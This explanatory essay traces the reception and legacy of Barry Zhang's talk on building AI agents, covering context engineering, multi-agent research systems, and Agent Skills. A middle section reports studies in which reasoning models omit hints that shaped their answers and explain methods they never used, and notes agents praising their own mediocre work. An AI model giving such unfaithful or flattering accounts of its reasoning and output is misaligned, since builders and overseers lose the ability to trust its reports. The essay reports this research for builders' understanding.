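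Advice on limits has shifted since the talk. Strong models still need facts such as the screen resolution, but they need fewer rules about what to do with them. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the team had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for its newest models. They removed examples and many "do not do this" rules, which could conflict with what a user asked for later. His colleague Cat Wu described an instruction to always check changes to a program's interface, which made little sense when the user only wanted a word replaced. Older models kept the long prompt. According to OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests and cut token use by 41–66%.

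### From 20,000 tokens to context engineering

Zhang said that all of the model's information about the current state of the world is in "ten to twenty k tokens". This was the typical size of an agent's context, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's limit was 200,000 tokens. A builder can read all of a 20,000-token context in about an hour.

Context windows and the amount of text in them have both grown. DeepSeek's 2026 report on its V4 model has "million-token context" in its title. By default, Claude Code allows a single tool response of up to 25,000 tokens, more than Zhang's figure for the whole state.

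A larger context window doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from September 2025, describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information less accurately as its window fills. One reason is that the model relates every token to every other, so a window ten times as long has a hundred times as many relationships. Another is that models see fewer long texts than short ones in training. The guide therefore recommends using the smallest set of useful tokens that is likely to produce the desired result.

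This work now goes by the name of context engineering, which *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026) defines as "curating what the model sees so that you get a better result". Anthropic's guide describes four main techniques:

- The agent keeps only references, such as file names or saved searches, and loads the contents when it needs them.
- In compaction, a model summarises a nearly full window, and the agent continues from the summary.
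- The agent writes notes to a file outside the window and reads them again later.
- A sub-agent does a long search in its own window and returns a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

These techniques make Zhang's exercise harder to do properly. In a simple loop, the trajectory and the context window are nearly the same, but they differ after compaction, so a builder who reads the full log sees more than the model did. Suppose the refund agent opens a record showing that the shop has already replaced one of the customer's kettles, and a later summary leaves this out. The agent then refunds the wrong kettle. The mistake looks stupid in the log, which still contains the record, but that fact wasn't in the window when the model decided. To see what the model had to work with, the builder has to look at the window as it was at that step.

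### Asking Claude about Claude

Since models can respond to ordinary language, Zhang suggested asking them for help. A builder can show Claude a system prompt and ask whether any instruction is ambiguous, or show it a tool description and ask whether the tool needs more or fewer parameters. His team often gave Claude an agent's whole trajectory and asked, "why do you think we made this decision right here?"

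Although the question uses "we", the model answering it has only the text of the trajectory and no access to the computation that produced it. It can still point out that two instructions conflict or that the agent never received the order number, and the builder can check either claim against the text.

Separate evaluators need supervision too. Rajasekaran found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and that it was much easier to make a separate evaluator critical than to make the generator critical of itself. But his evaluator worked poorly at first. It found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant, and he spent several rounds reading its logs and correcting its prompt.

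A model's account of its own reasons is weaker evidence. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested such accounts in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

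A model's explanation after the event can be wrong in a different way, by describing a method the model didn't use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. Models do have some access to their own internal states. In the later *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted concepts in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, too rarely to be much use for debugging.

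The two kinds of evidence can get mixed up because a trajectory often includes the agent's written reasoning, and a reviewer that takes this reasoning at face value will repeat any false explanation it contains. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* warns that models "don't always say what they mean" and tells builders to read the raw tool calls as well. Anthropic's engineers did this and noticed that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its web searches, which made the results worse. They fixed the problem by changing the tool's description.

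Zhang cautioned that asking Claude "shouldn't replace your own understanding of the context". A sensible builder treats Claude's answer as a guess, changes the suspected cause and reruns the agent several times. In Liu and Han's hardest tasks, about 13% of outcomes changed when nothing else did, so one success after an edit is poor evidence that the edit worked.

### Agents that improve their own tools

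Zhang's team already used models to improve tool descriptions. At the end of the talk, he suggested going further with a "meta tool" that agents would use to design and refine their own tools, so that a general agent could adapt to each job.

Anthropic tested part of this idea within months and described the work in *Writing effective tools for agents*, which Ken Aizawa wrote with contributions from Zhang and others. Engineers had agents attempt realistic tasks, recorded accuracy, errors and token use, and pasted the transcripts into Claude Code, which rewrote the tools. Claude's versions of the company's internal Slack and Asana tools did better on held-back tasks than the versions Anthropic's researchers had written by hand. Anthropic chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and engineers supervised the process, so the tests did not show an agent remaking its own tools during a task.

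*Harness Engineering* describes a more automatic system, which starts with only bash and revises its whole harness using records of its own runs. It solved 71.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Mini-SWE-agent, which uses only bash throughout, reportedly solved about 74%. The two results may come from different models, so they don't establish which approach is better, but there is no evidence yet from *Harness Engineering* that automatic redesign beats a good minimal harness.

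Claude Code's developers have moved towards fewer tools. Shihipar told Willison that they had removed the special search tools and let the model use bash instead. An agent with a command line can write a short script for each task, run it once and discard it, so it gets much of the flexibility Zhang wanted without needing a meta tool.

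## How was the talk received, and what became of its ideas?

Four months after the talk, Shawn Wang opened the organisers' next conference with a talk titled *Designing AI-Intensive Applications* (AI Engineer, 2025). He called Zhang's talk "extremely popular" and its guidance "received wisdom for how to build an agent".

Wang added that Anthropic's definition was only one of several, and that he didn't need this vocabulary to build his most useful product, AI News, a daily digest with more than 70,000 readers. It collects posts, then plans, summarises, formats and evaluates, in the same order every day. At the February summit Soumith Chintala, who led the machine-learning software PyTorch, had told Wang that he loved AI News but that it wasn't an agent. Wang argued, then conceded that it was a workflow. He now thought builders should compare how much a person puts into a system with how much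 useful output comes back, instead of arguing about labels. Zhang probably wouldn't have objected, since he had told the summit audience that he liked workflows.

People were still recommending the talk in 2026. The organiser of aiturtle, a study group for engineers, watched more than 20 talks and listed Zhang's first in *My favorite 4 talks from AI Engineer (with slides)*. Members often ask what an agent is, and Zhang's slide gave a definition and some code. The organiser also liked the attention to cost, because running an agent on Claude Opus in April 2026 had cost one presenter anywhere from $0.09 to more than $2 a run. A developer published study notes on Zhang's three principles on DEV Community after somebody reposted the video on X.

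Recommendations and view counts show how much attention the talk received, but not whether its advice is correct. None of these people reported comparing an agent built with Zhang's advice to one built without it, and Wang was praising a talk from his own conference.

### Responses to the essay

Anthropic's essay drew more detailed commentary than the talk. Willison called it "outstanding" and the clearest practical guide he had seen to systems that combine several model calls. He thought naming the five workflow patterns made them easier to reason about.

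The essay nearly went unnoticed on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The first posting drew little interest, and the second, a day later, found readers only because the site gives some overlooked submissions another chance. A commenter called Animats objected that an agent is a party who acts for somebody else, which matters when something goes wrong and a court has to decide who pays. Animats cited an airline that had to honour its chatbot's mistake. Another reader checked the ruling and found that the word "agents" came from the airline's own argument. The question of responsibility is still fair, and a definition based on who picks the next step doesn't answer it.

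The commenter ankit219 argued that agents did not work well in production because a model makes a different plan each time it attempts a task. Companies want a predictable plan, so they write it themselves and end up with a workflow. This matches what Pan and colleagues later found in most of their interviews. Others complained that the essay barely covered memory or governance, or asked who tests the tests. Another commenter, rybosome, strongly supported the warning about frameworks, having replaced one with ordinary Python and removed more than 1,000 lines of code without changing what the program did.

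### "Tools in a loop"

Zhang told the summit that agents are "models using tools in a loop". Schluntz and Zhang had already described agents in the essay as models that use tools in a loop based on feedback from the environment. During a day of talks at Anthropic's developer conference in May 2025, Willison (2025) grew annoyed that everybody talked about "agents" without defining the term, until Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined it in almost the same words as Zhang.

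By September, Willison (2025) had settled on his own definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal gives the loop a stopping point. He considered requiring that a user set the goal, but left that out because another model sometimes sets it in Claude Code and Claude Research.

This sequence doesn't show that Zhang coined the phrase or caused it to spread. Willison credited Anthropic in general, and he reproduced a joke diagram by Josh Bickett from November 2023 that defines an agent as "An LLM in a loop with an objective". Agreement on the definition also didn't extend beyond AI engineers. Willison noted that Sam Altman still described agents as systems that work for people independently, and that many business people meant a replacement for staff. He disliked the last meaning because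 software can't be held accountable for its actions. Animats had raised a similar concern.

### The forecast and Claude Research

Zhang predicted that many more multi-agent systems would be in production by the end of 2025. He said that agents can work in parallel and handle separate concerns, and that sub-agents protect the main agent's context window.

Zhang's own company soon provided an example when it released Claude's Research feature in April 2025, according to theaiengineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*. AI Engineer's profile notes that Zhang built a first prototype in a day but found production far harder. He and five others co-wrote Anthropic's June engineering account, *How we built our multi-agent research system*.

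In Research, a lead agent plans the work and hands parts of it to sub-agents, which search at the same time and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. That is a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40%, the system would have scored about 76%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the list among sub-agents and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

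The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many, so a team cost nearly four times as much as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Zhang and his colleagues concluded that a team of agents does better mostly because it uses enough tokens on the task. The 90.2% therefore includes the benefits of both dividing the work and using more tokens.

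Delegation went badly at first. The lead agent gave short assignments, such as researching the semiconductor shortage, and several sub-agents ran the same searches while other parts of the subject went uncovered. Zhang's advice to think like the agent helps explain why, since a sub-agent can't see the user's question or the other sub-agents' work unless somebody puts them in its context window. The team had the lead agent specify an objective, an output format, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of each task. Willison (2025), in a blog note on the account, also pointed out that early agents had launched 50 sub-agents for a simple query. He had been sceptical of multi-agent systems and wrote that the account had changed his mind.

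Nobody seems to have counted multi-agent systems across the industry at the start and end of 2025, so the forecast can't be checked exactly. It was right about the direction, though perhaps early for programmers. Osmani (2026) wrote in *The Code Agent Orchestra* in March 2026 that developers now managed teams of agents, but that most had worked with a single assistant six months earlier.

### The case against several agents

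Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents" in the same month as the Research account. In a session recorded in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan compared passing a task between agents to a game of telephone. His example was a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird. If one sub-agent builds the background and another builds the bird, neither sees the other's style choices, so the pieces may not fit. *Cognition / Devin* summarises his remedy as sharing an agent's full record with the others instead of single messages.

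The two companies disagreed less than the title suggests. Anthropic had itself written that most coding tasks offer less parallel work than research, and that agents were "not yet great at coordinating and delegating" in real time. Sub-agents that only read can waste money by duplicating each other's work, while those that write can break a program by making contradictory changes to it.

Later experiments have tried to separate the effect of using several agents from the effect of using more computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools and matched amounts of computation. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning game where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39%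 to 70% worse. Teams also tended to do worse once a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks, which suggests that the case for a team weakens as models improve. The statistical model behind the 45% threshold explained only 37% of the variation in scores, so the threshold is a rough guide.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a reason why teams of agents can do worse than a single agent. Information theory gives I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C), where Y is the correct answer, C is the full context, and M is the messages that agents write from it. This means the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. With equal reasoning budgets, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts, except when the budget was too small for useful reasoning. But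 the proof assumes that a model uses its whole context perfectly. Models recall less accurately as their context windows fill, so a team can still do better on tasks that involve a lot of reading, which are the tasks Anthropic built Research for.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and recalculated the results of one in which five agents debated their answers. The debate averaged 71.5%, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt and 74.7% for a vote among five independent attempts. Across the audit, teams had beaten a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those showed no gain over repeated attempts.

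Discussion between agents can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested six team designs on ten benchmarks with GPT-4.1, and five scored below a single agent overall. In one run of school mathematics problems, a team changed 36 correct first answers to wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers to correct ones. GPT-4.1 is an old model and most of these benchmarks are short questions, so the result is weak evidence about week-long coding projects.

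Cognition (2026) softened its position in practice, announcing in April 2026 that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents in a few specific ways. In Yan's follow-up, as summarised in gu-log's *multi-agent*, a reviewer starts with an empty context and finds about two bugs per pull request, other companies' models give advice, and a manager divides up larger jobs. Other agents may contribute ideas, but the writing stays in a single thread, which avoids the Flappy Bird problem.

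### How should agents talk to each other?

Zhang left open how agents could communicate asynchronously, without waiting for each other to finish a turn. In the first version of Research, the lead agent still had to wait for a whole group of sub-agents to finish before it could continue. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reported that problems with coordination and error handling prevented a more flexible design.

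By 2026 agents could at least work in parallel without talking to each other. Course slides from UT Austin describe an Anthropic experiment in which parallel agents built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file into a shared repository, where the others could see it. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) also found that agents did much of their coordination through shared files. They sent many introductions at the start of a run and far fewer messages afterwards, and naming one of them coordinator did not reliably improve results.

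Getting agents to exchange messages has proved easier than getting them to act on those messages. *AECP* (2026) describes three common failures from an earlier benchmark: an agent ignores a plan its partner has told it about, an agent promises a change and never makes it, or the agents never exchange the information they need. In the first two cases, the agents communicate but don't act on what was said. Zhang's question has working partial answers but no settled one, and in November 2026 researchers were still testing the basics. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compares coding agents that don't know about each other with agents that exchange messages, and with agents that receive their partner's requirement word for word.

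### From agents to skills

Zhang's next idea, Agent Skills, came from a prototype he had built to show that Claude Code, sold as a coding tool, was really a general-purpose agent. He wrote that "bash + filesystem were all we needed" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic launched Agent Skills on 16 October 2025, and Zhang presented it with Mahesh Murag in November in a talk called *Don't Build Agents, Build Skills Instead* (AI Engineer, 2025).

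They argued that a company needs one general agent that can access the right expertise, rather than separate agents for finance and law. They compared a mathematical genius who works out your taxes from first principles with a professional who has filed thousands of returns, whom most people would choose. The comparison also appears in Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills*.

A skill is a folder containing a main file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates and reference documents. At the start, the agent has only each skill's name and description in its context. It opens the instructions when a task calls for them, and the other files only if needed. If a company has 50 skills with 2,000 tokens of instructions each, loading them all would take 100,000 tokens, half of a 200,000-token window. If each name and description takes 100 tokens, the agent instead starts with 5,000 and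 adds 2,000 for each skill it opens.

Much of this continues the February talk. The loop is still simple, and the builder still worries about what is in the context window. Zhang had already said that his three example agents shared almost the same code, so running one agent with three folders was a small step. But in February a builder wrote expertise into the system prompt and tools of a particular agent, while in November the same agent could load and unload it.

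Skills also blur the distinction between agents and workflows. A shop could write a refund skill containing its policy and a script that checks the time limit. The agent would decide when to open the skill, but the check would run the same way every time. Zhang gave a similar example from his own work. Claude kept rewriting the same Python script to style slides, until he had it save the script in a skill. This partly fulfils the hope he expressed in February that agents would improve their own tools.

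The speakers gave no measurements of how much skills help, and listed testing and version control as work still to do. They also limited the claim to knowledge of procedures, which leaves out other kinds of memory. Others adopted the format, which became an open standard in December 2025. A speaker at a 2026 conference said their team had dropped its own format for agent instructions in favour of Skills (AI Engineer, 2026).

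### Did Anthropic give up on agents?

The November title was catchy and easy to misread. Within about a week, Ivers published an admiring summary under a sharper headline, *Anthropic: Stop Building Agents, Build Skills Instead*. The software company Moveworks announced that the industry was agreeing to stop building "swarms of agents", and added that it had been investing in the same philosophy with its own product. Videos in late 2026 went further, taking the talk to mean that Anthropic had given up on agents.

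Skills still depend on agents, because a skill is a folder of files that does nothing until an agent decides to open it, reads the instructions and runs the scripts. As Duong's notes, *Don't Build Agents, Build Skills Instead* (2026), make clear, Zhang and Murag rejected only the idea of building a separate agent for each field. In a later Sequoia Capital podcast, *Anthropic’s Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang* (2026), the leaders of Anthropic's developer platform were still talking about helping agents work together.

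Neither Schluntz nor Anthropic appears to have withdrawn the 2024 advice. Anthropic has updated the model names in the essay's examples but otherwise left the advice in place, and has published more specialised guides alongside it. Its engineering posts from autumn 2025 include guides to writing tools, managing context and building agents with its Agent SDK.

Anthropic's advice on using several agents is now more specific than the essay's. Its later guide recommends them when irrelevant material is filling one agent's context window, when work can run in parallel, or when parts of a job need different specialists. Zhang gave nearly the same reasons on stage. According to the summary by gu-log (2026), one warning sign is an agent with more than 20 tools that has started to pick the wrong ones.
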